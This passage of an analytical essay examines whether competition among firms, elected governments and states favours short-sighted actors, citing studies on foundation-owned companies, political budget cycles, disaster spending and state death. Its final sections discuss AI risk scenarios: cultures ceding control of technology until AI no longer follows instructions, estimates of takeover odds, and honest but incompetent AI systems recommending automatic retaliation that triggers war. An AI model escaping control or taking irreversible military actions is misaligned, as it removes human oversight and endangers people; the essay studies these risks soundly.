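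Family firms are another common example of patient ownership, because parents may want to pass the business on. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) cites studies that tend to find that family firms survive longer than others. One German study scored companies on their long-term behaviour from 0 to 1, and family firms averaged 0.59 compared with 0.54 for the rest. But another study found that family firms invested less in long-term projects, especially research. A family may keep its company going for generations by borrowing little and refusing to sell, which takes patience but not necessarily long-range plans. Heirs can also quarrel or want to take their money out.

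### How long foundation-owned companies last

Some founders avoid such quarrels by giving their company to a foundation, a non-profit body with no owners of its own. The foundation's charter usually requires it to preserve the company, and often to spend the dividends it receives on a cause such as scientific research. Bosch, Rolex and the brewer Carlsberg belong to foundations like this. These companies are useful for testing the claim because nobody can sell the foundation's stake for personal gain, and the foundation's commitment to the company is in writing.

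Thomsen and colleagues followed 394 foundation-owned companies and about 50,000 others in Denmark from 2003 to 2012. From these records, they estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies last beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of the others.

This comparison is biased in favour of foundation-owned companies, because a founder typically gives a company away some thirty years after starting it, and companies that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also looked at companies that had reached age 30. By age 60, 30% of the foundation-owned companies had disappeared, compared with 80% of the others. If the rate of loss was constant, about 1.2% of the remaining foundation-owned companies and 5.2% of the remaining others disappeared each year.

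Part of that gap could still come from size, since the foundation-owned companies had 817 employees on average and the others had 38. In a separate analysis that adjusts for size, profitability and industry, the odds that a foundation-owned company would disappear in a given year were about 36% lower than for other companies. The odds were about 29% lower than for family firms, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

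Founders may also choose a foundation when the company already suits one, with steady profits and little need for outside money. Many companies that disappear from the records have merged with another, perhaps at an excellent price. A foundation whose charter requires it to keep the company will usually refuse such an offer, so some of the extra survival reflects the charter. A takeover still counts for the claim about selection, because someone else now gives the company its instructions. But the old owners leave with money they can use for their own aims.

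Foundation-owned companies financed 11 percentage points more of their assets with owners' money instead of debt, after similar adjustments. This fits Dutta and Radner's model, in which companies that keep larger reserves outlast those that maximise payouts to investors. But foundation-owned companies scored only slightly higher than other companies, 0.48 compared with 0.46, on an index of long-term behaviour adapted from the German study. The difference was largest in financing. Among companies with at least 100 employees, the foundation-owned ones scored lower than the rest on investment. They seem more cautious than other companies, but not much more inclined to make long-term bets.

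### How fast they grow

A company can last for a century and still shrink as a share of the economy. Block and Fathollahi (2022), in *Foundation ownership and firm growth*, matched 204 foundation-owned companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland with companies of similar size in the same industries. Between 2010 and 2019, the foundation-owned companies' sales grew 2.33 percentage points a year more slowly. At that rate, a foundation-owned company would have half the sales of its match after about thirty years.

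This is the best evidence for the claim among studies of companies. But Block and Fathollahi attribute the gap mainly to caution. The gap was widest among the fastest-growing companies, and very fast growth can strain a company's cash and threaten its survival. Foundations are also reluctant to issue new shares, which would dilute their control, so their companies have to pay for most of their growth out of profits. A patient owner who was willing to take risks and raise outside money wouldn't face either limit.

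The number of employees grew no more slowly than at the matched companies. A company can raise its sales without hiring by charging more or outsourcing work, so sales may exaggerate the difference. The figures also include growth through takeovers, which Block and Fathollahi couldn't separate out with their data.

Foundation-owned companies grow more slowly than ordinary ones but survive longer, so which group gains ground depends on which difference is larger. If the Danish figures for companies aged 30 to 60 apply, the share of companies that disappears each year is 4 percentage points lower for the foundation-owned group, which more than makes up for its growth being 2.33 points slower. But if 2.8% of ordinary companies disappear each year, the average in the Danish data, and the odds of disappearing are 36% lower for foundation-owned ones, the survival advantage is only about 1 point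 and the foundation-owned group loses ground.

Both calculations assume that the companies that disappear are as large as those that remain. They tend to be smaller, so survival matters less than the calculations suggest. The figures on growth and survival also come from different countries. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether foundation-owned companies as a group are growing faster or slower than other companies.

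### Profits, loans and rarity

Foundation-owned companies don't appear to be less profitable than others. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) compared listed foundation-owned companies from more than 40 countries with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries, using data from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies did at least as well on both profit and market value relative to assets. Investors also reacted more favourably to their takeover announcements, although one might expect managers without profit-seeking owners to overpay.

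The sample included only 97 foundation-owned companies, and founders' decisions to set up foundations are far from random. Foundations also paid for the research. German studies of profitability disagree, according to Block and Fathollahi's review. One found that foundation-owned companies were slightly more profitable than listed companies, and a later one found the opposite.

Lenders seem to like foundation-owned companies. *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (2024) finds that banks give them better loan terms than they give companies controlled by families or institutional investors. Shareholders seem less keen. Block and Fathollahi cite a study in which share prices rose when a foundation announced that it would reduce its stake, and didn't react when one announced an increase. A long-term owner can therefore find it easier to borrow money but harder to raise it by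 selling shares.

Few companies are owned by foundations. An article published by Carlsbergfondet, the foundation that controls Carlsberg, gives a very rough estimate of 4,300 independent foundation-owned companies, or 0.002% of all the companies in the world. This doesn't show that competition has weeded them out, because a type of company can stay rare when few people start one, even if those that exist do well. A founder has to give away a fortune to create a foundation-owned company, and most would rather sell the company or leave it to their children. Thomsen and colleagues note that American law also heavily penalises foundations that hold a controlling stake of 20% or more in a business.

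### Doubts about widespread short-termism

People have warned for decades that American managers care too much about quick results. *Long-Term Bias* (Barzuza and Talley, 2019) mentions a 1980 *Harvard Business Review* article that blamed this habit for making American companies less competitive. If the warning had been right, corporate profits should have fallen long ago, but the economist Steven Kaplan, whom the paper cites, observed in 2017 that they were near an all-time high. High share prices relative to profits also count against the warning, because an investor who pays thirty times a company's yearly profit is mostly paying for profits many years off.

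The law professor Mark Roe objects more generally that if stock market pressure made companies throw away long-run value, companies and investors could make money by preventing it. Their options include private ownership and shares that give founders extra votes.

These are good reasons to doubt that short-termism is ruining companies, but they are weaker evidence that it does no harm. In Terry's model, earnings pressure makes companies more valuable while it slows the economy, so we would expect high share prices. Profits can also be high because companies face little competition. And if Roe's remedies worked fully, boards would already have adopted long-term pay wherever it helped, and share prices wouldn't have risen after the narrow votes for it that Flammer and Bansal studied.

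Barzuza and Talley think that many managers have the opposite fault, and are too optimistic about their own long-term projects. A little optimism does more damage in a long project than in a short one. Suppose each step of a project has an 80% chance of working, but the manager thinks it is 85%. With two steps, the manager estimates a 72% chance of success when the actual chance is 64%. With ten steps, the estimate is 20% and the actual chance is 11%, so the project looks almost twice as promising as it is. The manager of a long project also waits longer for bad news, and can always say it is too early to judge. One of Barzuza and Talley's examples is Marissa Mayer, who in 2016 was still defending an unfinished turnaround at Yahoo by saying that such things can take "five, six, seven years".

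Barzuza and Talley suggest that impatient shareholders may be useful as a counterweight to such managers. The studies they cite on activist hedge funds, which buy shares in a company and push for changes, have mixed results. One found that the rise in a company's value after an activist arrived didn't fade within five years, while another found that companies with an activist did worse in the long run than similar ones without. Target companies cut their research spending, but in one study they got more patents and citations out of what was left.

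If Barzuza and Talley are right, some patient companies will fail because they forecast badly, as Blume and Easley's work on patience and beliefs would predict. A short horizon would then help a company only by keeping it away from projects it can't judge, and a patient company with better forecasts would do better than a short-sighted one.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Measure | Design | Size of effect | Bearing on selection |
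|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues | Willingness to give up value | Survey of 401 finance executives | 55% would delay a project | Shows adaptation only |
| Asker and colleagues | Investment | Public companies against similar private ones | Public companies invest substantially less | Pressure may cost public companies ground |
| Terry | Research spending | Companies just meeting forecasts against those just missing | Growth 4.4 points lower | Shows adaptation; in the model, a one-off gain of 1% in value |
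| Flammer and Bansal | Share price, profit and sales | Close shareholder votes | 1.14% on the day of the vote; faster sales growth later | Against the claim, for large listed companies |
| McKinsey index, from Klement | Revenue | Correlation | 47% ahead of peers | Against the claim, but weak |
| Thomsen and colleagues | Survival | Danish foundation-owned companies against others | Yearly odds of disappearing 36% lower | Against the claim; no clear difference from family firms |
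| Block and Fathollahi | Sales growth | 204 matched pairs | 2.33 points a year slower | For the claim, though caution may explain it |
| Schröder and Thomsen | Profit and market value | Matched listed companies in over 40 countries | At least as high | No sign of a handicap in profit |

The evidence that managers adapt to pressure is much stronger than the evidence that short-sighted companies displace far-sighted ones. Only the work on votes, survival and sales growth comes close to testing displacement, and most of it is evidence against displacement. The exception is that foundation-owned companies grow more slowly, by more than 2 percentage points a year, which would matter if the gap lasted.

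### Goals that do not raise profits

In nearly all these studies, a long-term company is one that makes its profits later. A company that spends thirty years cornering the market for insulin would count as far-sighted. The exercise-app firm that tells a man with a sore knee to stop running would count only if he came back as a customer. So even strong evidence that patient companies prosper would do little to show whether companies can survive competition while pursuing goals that never bring in money.

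Foundation-owned companies provide some of the little evidence there is. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) describes them as responsible employers that pay well and dismiss staff less often. Schröder and Thomsen's study of listed companies between 2003 and 2020, summarised by Copenhagen Business School in *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability*, found that foundation-owned companies also had better environmental and social ratings. An article from IE University puts this advantage at 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points across 28 countries and reports that the companies remained financially competitive.

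Ratings like these are themselves measurable targets. A company can often improve its score by publishing a policy, whether or not anyone's life gets better. Some of the good behaviour may also be another way of making profits later, for example if loyal staff work harder.

A foundation can also pursue its cause without putting the company at a competitive disadvantage, by funding science with the dividends that other owners would spend on themselves. Schröder and Thomsen found that companies owned by charitable foundations did at least as well financially as those owned by foundations that support a family. An earlier German study, cited by Block and Fathollahi, found that the companies owned by family foundations were more profitable. Neither result shows what happens when the company itself bears the cost of the goal, as the exercise-app firm does each time it sends a customer home to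 rest.

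## Testing the claim on elected governments

Flood defences and vaccination campaigns rarely make a profit, so companies leave most of this work to governments. In a democracy, the winner of an election decides how much to spend on it. Elections can select among office-holders faster than markets select among companies, because a short-sighted candidate who wins by a single vote gets control of the whole budget at once, while a short-sighted company may need decades to outgrow a patient one.

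If elections favour the short-sighted, leaders who spend on distant results should lose office more often than those who don't. Leaders might instead adapt, keeping their jobs by becoming short-sighted before each election.

As with new firms in a market, new candidates can keep far-sighted leaders from disappearing. Suppose half of all new leaders are far-sighted, there are no term limits, and far-sighted leaders win re-election 45% of the time while short-sighted ones win 55%. A far-sighted leader then serves 1.8 terms on average and a short-sighted one 2.2, so far-sighted leaders are in office 45% of the time. Their share would keep falling only if parties also nominated fewer of them.

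### A boom before each election

In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus published a model of the *political business cycle*, in which governments stimulate the economy before elections and everyone is worse off afterwards. Drazen (2001), in *The Political Business Cycle After 25 Years*, calls it the pioneering formal model of such manipulation. A review from the Independent Institute suggests that President Nixon's re-election campaign may have inspired the model.

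The government in the model cares only about winning, and voters judge it by recent unemployment and inflation. Low unemployment pushes inflation up, but with a delay. Suppose that each point of unemployment below 6% adds half a point to inflation the following year, and each point above 6% takes half a point off. A government could then repeat this pattern every term:

| Year of term | Unemployment | Inflation |
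|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 4% |
| 2 | 7% | 3% |
| 3 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 4 (election) | 4% | 3% |

Voters who look only at the election year see low unemployment and modest inflation. Over the whole term, unemployment averages 6% and inflation about 3.1%, and the government could have held both at those rates every year. The boom wins votes only if people have largely forgotten the first two years.

Nordhaus (1989) later defended voters who judge governments this simply. Most people can't tell the effects of policy from those of outside events, so using unemployment or inflation as a rough guide may be reasonable.

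The original cycle has little support in the data. Brender and Drazen (2005), in *Political Budget Cycles in New versus Established Democracies*, note that studies have found little sign of a regular rise in economic activity before elections, especially in developed countries. Governments also lose the main tool in the model, control of interest rates, when the central bank is independent. But they still control taxes and spending, so economists began looking for election cycles in budgets.

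### Why a good leader might neglect the sewers

Spending can shift before elections even if voters are rational and forget nothing. Rogoff (1990), in *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles*, showed how this could happen when voters see some kinds of spending sooner than others.

Suppose a mayor's ability lasts from one year to the next, so voters want to keep an able one. The mayor knows how able she is, while the voters have to guess. Before the election they can see the roads she has built, but they find out about the sewers only afterwards. She wants to stay in office and also cares about the town.

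An able mayor gets 110 units of public works out of the town's taxes, and an ordinary mayor gets 100. Both would prefer to split this equally between roads and sewers. If an able mayor built 55 units of roads, an ordinary one could match her by cutting sewers to 45. He would be willing to, because it would do the town little harm, so voters couldn't tell the two apart by their roads.

The able mayor therefore builds more roads, say 70 units, and has 40 left for sewers. An ordinary mayor who matched this would have only 30 left. If the town values each doubling of roads or of sewers equally, building 70 units of roads reduces welfare more than twice as much in the ordinary mayor's town as in the able mayor's. If the ordinary mayor decides that another term isn't worth this damage, he goes back to an equal split. Voters who see 70 units of roads can then correctly infer that their mayor is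 able and re-elect her.

In this model, elections select for ability, but an able mayor neglects the sewers to show voters that she is able. She may do this even if she cares a great deal about the state of the sewers in fifty years, because otherwise voters would mistake her for an ordinary mayor. Election-year spending can benefit voters by showing them which mayors to keep, so banning it could leave them with worse leaders.

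*Conditional Political Budget Cycles*, by Svensson and Shi, presents a later model in which leaders set the budget before they know how competent they will be. All of them therefore spend more before an election, which is pure adaptation. This increase is larger when holding office brings greater private benefits and smaller when more voters are informed.

### Where budgets loosen before elections

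Shi and Svensson (2006), in *Political budget cycles*, found that government deficits rise by almost 1% of GDP on average in election years, and by more in developing countries. Brender and Drazen traced the effect to new democracies, which they defined as countries holding their first four competitive elections. In their data on 68 democracies from 1960 to 2001, the budget balance worsened in election years by 0.87% of GDP in new democracies and by 0.11% in older ones, though the 0.11% could easily be chance.

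Brender and Drazen's explanation is that voters and journalists need experience and reliable figures to recognise a pre-election spending spree. If this is right, the cycle should fade as a democracy ages.

These studies compare election years with other years in the same country, so they can detect leaders adapting to elections but can't show whether voters remove leaders who refuse to adapt. They can also miss the behaviour Rogoff described, because a mayor who moves money from sewers to roads leaves the deficit unchanged.

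Researchers disagree about how much of the budget cycle is real. Philips (2016), in *Seeing the forest through the trees*, combined 1,198 estimates from 88 studies. After allowing for the other factors each study considered, the average partial correlation between elections and the budget balance was −0.11. Squaring this figure suggests that elections explain only about 1% of the variation those other factors leave unexplained. For spending, the correlation was about 0.05, which suggests a share of about 0.25%. Philips found signs that studies reporting a cycle were more likely to be published, but a small cycle remained after he corrected for this.

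Mandon and Cazals (2019), in *Political Budget Cycles*, analysed 1,037 regressions from 46 studies and were more sceptical. They found little, if any, systematic evidence that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election, and much clearer evidence that researchers selectively report such manipulation. The results may differ partly because Philips included local governments. His largest effect, for grants from one level of government to another, was more than twice the average for all spending.

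### Whether deficits win elections

A direct test of selection is whether leaders who run deficits are more likely to be re-elected. *How Do Budget Deficits and Economic Growth Affect Reelection Prospects?* (Brender and Drazen, 2008) found no group of countries in which deficits helped leaders win re-election. In developed countries and older democracies, deficits reduced their chances.

In an earlier version of their paper, which covered 347 election campaigns in 74 democracies, Brender and Drazen (2006) estimated that improving the election-year budget balance by 1% of GDP raised a leader's chance of re-election by 7 to 9 percentage points in developed or established democracies. If careful leaders in these democracies won re-election 58% of the time and careless ones 50%, and new leaders were equally likely to be either, careful leaders would hold office about 54% of the time.

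Deficits may harm re-election less than these results suggest, since a leader who expects to lose may spend more out of desperation. But *Economic determinants*, a paper on why governments lose power, cites a study by Alesina, Carloni and Lecce with a similar finding. In 19 developed countries between 1975 and 2008, voters did not systematically remove governments that cut deficits quickly.

A deficit is also an imperfect measure of short-sightedness. A government can borrow to build a railway that lasts a century, or balance its budget by letting bridges rust. Evidence that elections don't favour governments that overspend therefore doesn't rule out that they favour governments that neglect maintenance.

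In new democracies, leaders run larger deficits before elections, although the deficits don't seem to win votes. The leaders may be wrong about what voters want. Voters there reward economic growth over a leader's whole term but give no extra reward for growth in the election year, which conflicts with Nordhaus's model of forgetful voters.

### Disaster relief and preparedness

Preparing for disasters is a better test because it is a long-term investment with a measurable return. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared disaster spending with votes for the president's party in American counties between 1988 and 2004. Relief spending, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, won votes, but preparedness spending, such as flood control, did not. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage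 points there.

Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in a single four-year election cycle. Their estimate rose to about $15 when they included all later cycles, with the savings in each worth about a third less than in the one before.

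These figures are uncertain. Given the standard error, the $7 could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The figures are also averages, and if governments fund the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will prevent less damage than the one before. But preparedness would still be worthwhile at a fraction of the estimated return.

Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals. Grants to local governments for clearing debris, for instance, won no votes. This suggests that people respond to money they receive themselves. But almost no preparedness spending went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra couldn't tell whether it would have won votes if it had.

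A president would lose surprisingly few votes by spending more on disaster preparedness and less on relief. On Healy and Malhotra's figures, it takes about $27,000 of relief to gain one vote, so moving $291 million from relief to preparedness, or about $1 per American, would lose about 11,000 votes out of roughly 100 million. If the money worked as well as the average preparedness dollar, it would prevent more than $4 billion of damage. Voters would hardly ever remove a president for this, but they wouldn't reward him either, so the problem looks more like a lack of incentive to invest than selection against leaders who do.

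### Whether voters object to prevention

Voters may fail to reward preparedness because they never hear about it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% preferred the reverse. Prevention also had majority support among Republicans and among people who distrusted the government. A second survey in 2023, when Covid was less prominent, had similar results.

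Gilens and colleagues also asked people to judge imaginary governors running for re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and others had refused to. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. Extra spending on prevention raised the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, while extra spending on relief raised it by 1.5.

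Survey respondents may be more generous to a hypothetical governor than to a real one who has raised their taxes. To check the surveys against real votes, Gilens and colleagues looked at 11 state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures had put on general-election ballots since 1990. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all referendums put on the ballot this way over a similar period. Some of the 11 votes followed a recent disaster, so the results may overstate support at other times.

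The surveys don't contradict Healy and Malhotra's results, because Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had done, whereas voters seldom hear when a storm drain prevents a flood. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports another study that attributes opposition to missing or mistaken information about the benefits, not to a lack of experience with disasters.

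Politicians may also misread the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think people care more about relief than preparedness. Leaders who neglect prevention for this reason are adapting to a pressure that may not exist, and better polling might change their behaviour without an election.

### Long-term policies that governments have adopted

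Elected governments sometimes impose costs now for benefits decades later. Alan Jacobs's book *Governing for the Long Term* (2011) examines pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. In the late 1990s, Canada began raising its pension contribution rate from under 6% of covered earnings to 9.9%, partly to build up a fund for future retirees. Jacobs argues that leaders make such investments when they feel safe at the next election, expect the policy to work, and can overcome opposition from the groups that would pay. His cases show that governments can invest for the long term, but not how often they fail to do so.

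Voters have approved large investments too. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, mostly for levees in the Central Valley. Support was 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the money would not protect. Experts had warned about the levees before, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005.

Support for a long project can fade before the work is finished. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began improving the city's levees and planned to finish in 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina hit. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called them the top concern. The two surveys asked different questions,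 so the drop is probably smaller than it looks, but it fits Sahoo's account of governments that shift their attention to the latest crisis.

Some institutions reduce the pressure to spend before elections. Philips's review cites studies in which election-year deficits were smaller where budgets were more transparent or legally required to balance. A balanced-budget rule binds every leader, as a law would bind both exercise-app firms, but it doesn't stop a mayor from paying for roads by neglecting sewers.

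### Distant results and invisible results

The evidence that elections penalise distant results is weaker than the phrase "myopic voters" suggests. Healy and Malhotra found that relief spending in the year before an election won about as many votes as spending over three years, and that preparedness projects completed within one presidential term did no better than longer ones. The first result, which they took as evidence against short-sightedness, concerns whether voters remember the past rather than whether they care about the future. The second compares projects by completion date, but a levee completed before the election may have no visible benefit until a flood ten years later.

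The surveys and referendums are better evidence, because people supported prevention knowing that the benefits would come later. The estimated return on preparedness also makes impatience an unlikely explanation. If a dollar prevents $7 of damage within four years, even a voter who cares only about the next presidential term should want to spend it.

The case for a bias against invisible results is stronger. Voters reward cheques they receive but not collective protection, and they favour prevention when a survey tells them who paid for it. Governments also invest heavily in some highly visible kinds of prevention, such as airport security after the September 2001 attacks.

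In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency tried to make preparedness more visible through Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic vote share in those counties rose by 1.9 percentage points relative to other counties. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake hit the Seattle area. Observers credited the programme with limiting the damage there.

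Publicity can show voters a new levee before it has stopped a flood, but it can't show them benefits that nobody can check for fifty years. The two biases are hard to separate for aims that distant, and none of these studies measures how voters treat such aims. A leader may also have to choose between the most effective project and the one voters will notice. The able mayor faces this choice when she builds roads, and she would face it even if every voter cared about the next century.

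## Testing the claim on rivalry between states

Some scholars think the threat of conquest by stronger neighbours has shaped governments much as the threat of bankruptcy is supposed to shape firms. If they are right, countries that spent on distant or hard-to-measure aims should have lost land, influence or independence to rivals that spent on armies and industry.

### The argument that war selects states

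The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made this argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall, 2022) traces it to the economics of Alchian and Friedman, although Waltz cited neither. Waltz's theory doesn't require leaders to be rational. In it, states that depend heavily on others or put ideology ahead of advantage tend to decline, and the remaining states copy those that are doing well.

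The sociologist Charles Tilly gave a similar account of European history. Rulers needed armies to win wars, and they built tax offices to pay for those armies. Over several centuries, states that could afford large armies absorbed many that couldn't. Soldiers and tax receipts are easy to count, so on his account competition selected for measurable power.

The average European state with at least one city lasted less than a century, according to Works in Progress' *the entrepreneurial state*, which draws on city populations between 800 and 1850. But small states did better than Tilly's account implies. In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), Scott Abramson used data on European states from 1100 to 1790 and found that small ones continued to thrive long after large armies were supposed to have made them obsolete. He puts more weight on economic conditions than on war.

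### How often states die

In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died every three years on average, and about a quarter of the states that existed in that period died violently. The world then had about a third as many states as it has now. If there were roughly 65, each had about a 0.5% chance of dying in a given year. Ordinary Danish companies disappeared at more than five times that rate.

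A state's location mattered more than Waltz's theory might suggest. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that states lying between two rivals were significantly more likely to die than others, even after allowing for their power and alliances. Each rival fears that the other will take the country in the middle, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Poland, for example, lay between Austria, Prussia and Russia, which divided it up between 1772 and 1795. Fazal found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival.

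Rendall quotes a scholar who makes the same point about the Second World War. Germany occupied Belgium and Norway but not Switzerland or Sweden, and it is hard to believe that the Swiss and the Swedes had run much better foreign policies.

After 1945, conquest almost stopped. In *State Death*, Fazal (2008) credits an international norm against it, which the United States supported. In a later article, she adds that nuclear weapons made war between great powers more dangerous, and that trade gave countries access to foreign resources without an invasion. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, no country had tried to take over another recognised country outright for more than thirty years.

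The role of the norm is disputed. Douglas Lemke's *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) looks only at the developing world and does not find the same fall in deaths among sovereign states there. Deaths did become less common among what Lemke calls territorial contenders, which control land without international recognition. Somaliland is one example, according to a note on his book from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. A norm about sovereign states would not easily explain this pattern, so something else may have protected the richer countries.

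Secure borders, whatever their cause, can protect bad government. Fazal's example is Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, who could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to defend the borders. This short-sighted ruler lasted because competition was weak. Fiercer competition might have removed him sooner or made him spend more on soldiers.

### Why imitation matters more than conquest

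States die so rarely that selection among them is slow even if the wrong policy is quite dangerous. In a world of 60 states, suppose half neglect their defences and are twice as likely to die as the rest. If the average chance of death is 0.5% a year, about 13 states will die in fifty years, and the neglectful ones will still make up about 46% of those left. Luck could easily hide the difference, since there is roughly a one-in-seven chance that the careful half loses at least as many states as the neglectful half. Among five great powers, the same death rate means an average of one death every forty years, so selection would have almost no effect.

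Conquest isn't always permanent either. Fazal reports that about half of the states destroyed by force since 1816 later re-emerged, and that they were more likely to if their people resisted.

Waltz replied that selection can work without states dying. In an industry with a few giant firms, bankruptcies are rare, but some firms still gain ground on others. Rendall develops this into a theory of influence. Sweden gave up competing as a great power and had about three centuries of relative calm. Prussia kept competing and came to dominate Germany, which then twice tried to dominate Europe and ended up divided. Sweden's policy was better for survival, but Prussia's had more effect on everyone else. The most powerful states will therefore tend to be ones whose institutions and beliefs favour expansion.

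This supports selection for accumulation, with influence as the resource. It says little about short horizons, because a state can pursue influence for centuries.

Influence also spreads through adaptation, when other states copy a successful one. Nationalism helped Napoleon's France conquer half of Europe. European monarchs could see its military value, but it threatened their right to rule, so for decades they kept its supporters out of power. By the late nineteenth century, governments had learned to use national feeling for their own purposes, and Germany, which had copied the French example, had become stronger than France. So a method can spread among rivals without any of them being destroyed, but leaders may resist it for a long time if copying it threatens their rule.

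Rendall also describes a policy that helped at first and did harm later. Extreme nationalism let Germany and Japan mobilise resources quickly in the 1930s, then provoked the coalition that defeated them. A government that cared only about the next five years might have thought the policy worthwhile. To win in the long run, such a government would have to make its lead permanent before its rivals could combine against it.

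Democracies have not lost out to more aggressive states, although their voters often prefer security to expansion. Rendall argues that the Soviet Union competed harder in the Cold War but had a smaller economy, and that the democracies' greater productivity made up for their weaker effort. He compares the democracies with worker-run firms, which often survive for decades without maximising profit. The selection argument has to rule out offsetting strengths such as higher productivity.

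### When a rival country becomes more productive

In Critch's story of cultures A and B, the subculture that makes A more productive spreads to B by imitation, because B's leaders feel threatened. The story doesn't require any state to die, so the rarity of state death is not an objection to it.

The scenario depends on A's own leaders missing their chance to stop the subculture. Critch supposes that the subculture comes to dominate public discussion in A, and that by the time A is threatening B, A's leaders have little power to suppress it. Eventually even the people who favoured efficiency lose control through carelessness or give it up by choice.

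The timing depends on how much faster A grows. Suppose B's leaders feel threatened once A's economy is one and a half times the size of theirs. If the two economies start out equal, that takes about twenty years when A's annual growth rate is 2 percentage points higher, and about four years when it is 10 points higher.

Obedient AI could shorten the next step. B's government could tell its AI to work out what A is doing and copy it, and the AI would try. B's leaders might still hesitate, as the European monarchs did, because a new class of very rich company owners could threaten them as much as nationalists threatened kings. But delay would hurt B more if its rival is growing at 10 points a year.

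### War between blocs that save at different rates

Christiano thought the gap between high and low savers would compound too slowly to do much damage by itself. He worried more about violence, specifically a space race in which nobody's property is secure and war between blocs with different savings rates.

He didn't explain how such a war would start. It could start because a bloc that consumes more of its income expects to be the weaker side in future, so its leaders may prefer to fight while the two sides are still level. The other bloc could promise never to exploit its later strength, but as with the rivals on either side of Poland, the promise may be hard to believe.

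The incentive to start a war also depends on the size of the gap in growth rates. At the 0.12 points a year in the savings example, the high-saving bloc would be only 13% ahead after a century, which would give the other bloc little reason to fight. At 2 points, it would be more than seven times as large. War is dangerous for both blocs, but it could let the one that consumes more keep a share of the world that it would lose in peace.

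Christiano concluded that people should discuss which agreements would prevent these wars. Critch agreed that the wars were a concern. Obedient AI could help each side draft a treaty and predict how the balance of power would change, but neither government would automatically know what the other had told its AI to do.

### Shulman's case for restraint

Carl Shulman argued in the same exchange that the great powers would stop a race before it killed everyone. They already regulate companies, have invaded small countries for far less serious reasons, and have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If AI is obedient enough not to lie to its users about a coming catastrophe, a president's AI adviser will warn that the race will kill everyone, including the president.

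The adviser could also help the government detect and suppress any attempt by an AI company to overthrow it. As for rivalry between countries, Shulman thought the powers able to force a slowdown were few enough to reach a bargain and rich enough to pay for it.

Shulman's figures for economic output make the superpowers look less dominant than he suggests. In those figures, the United States and its allies produce $40 trillion and China $14 trillion, together about 42% of the world total of $130 trillion. But only the world total appears to be adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, so the true share is higher. He also noted that AI and computing are more concentrated than output as a whole. He granted that the situation would change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could prevent it.

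In 2021, Critch estimated a chance of at least 10% that, this century, two or more cultures would each keep reducing their control over their technology and its safety until humanity died out against its will. He put the chance of a single power or system taking over the world at no more than about 3%. Both estimates had fallen over the previous three years because computer scientists had begun to discuss the dangers more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

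The 10% is Critch's judgement, expressed as the price he would pay for a bet. It also covers cases where AI is not obedient, since a culture that gives up control of its technology may end up with technology that no longer follows instructions.

Shulman conceded that the United States and China "might well wreck the world by knowingly taking gargantuan risks", even with honest AI advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He still held that most of the danger disappears if AI reliably tries to help its users. In his view, competition is dangerous mainly because it tempts people to give too much freedom to AI that doesn't reliably try to help them.

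Another reader proposed a scenario in which a war starts although nobody wants it and no AI intends it. Governments hand military decisions to AI systems that are honest but much worse at bargaining than anyone realises. The systems recommend threatening automatic retaliation, and sincerely assure government leaders that this is safe. Then something triggers the retaliation, and the fighting moves too fast for people to stop it.

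Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent systems, because AI powerful enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons should be able to forecast the risk. The reader answered that leaders might see the systems do well at other tasks and assume they were good at this one too.

Shulman has the stronger argument about extinction, because even a very selfish leader with two years left in office wants to be alive when the term ends. His reply is weaker against a slower loss. If an AI adviser reports that the race will leave people poorer in friendship or freedom in sixty years, a leader who cares only about the next election can ignore the warning, and an obedient AI won't overrule that choice. Shulman expected leaders to treat extinction like the threat of nuclear war, and contrasted this with the altruism needed to time climate policy well.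 The gradual version of the claim looks more like climate policy.

### What governments were doing in late 2026

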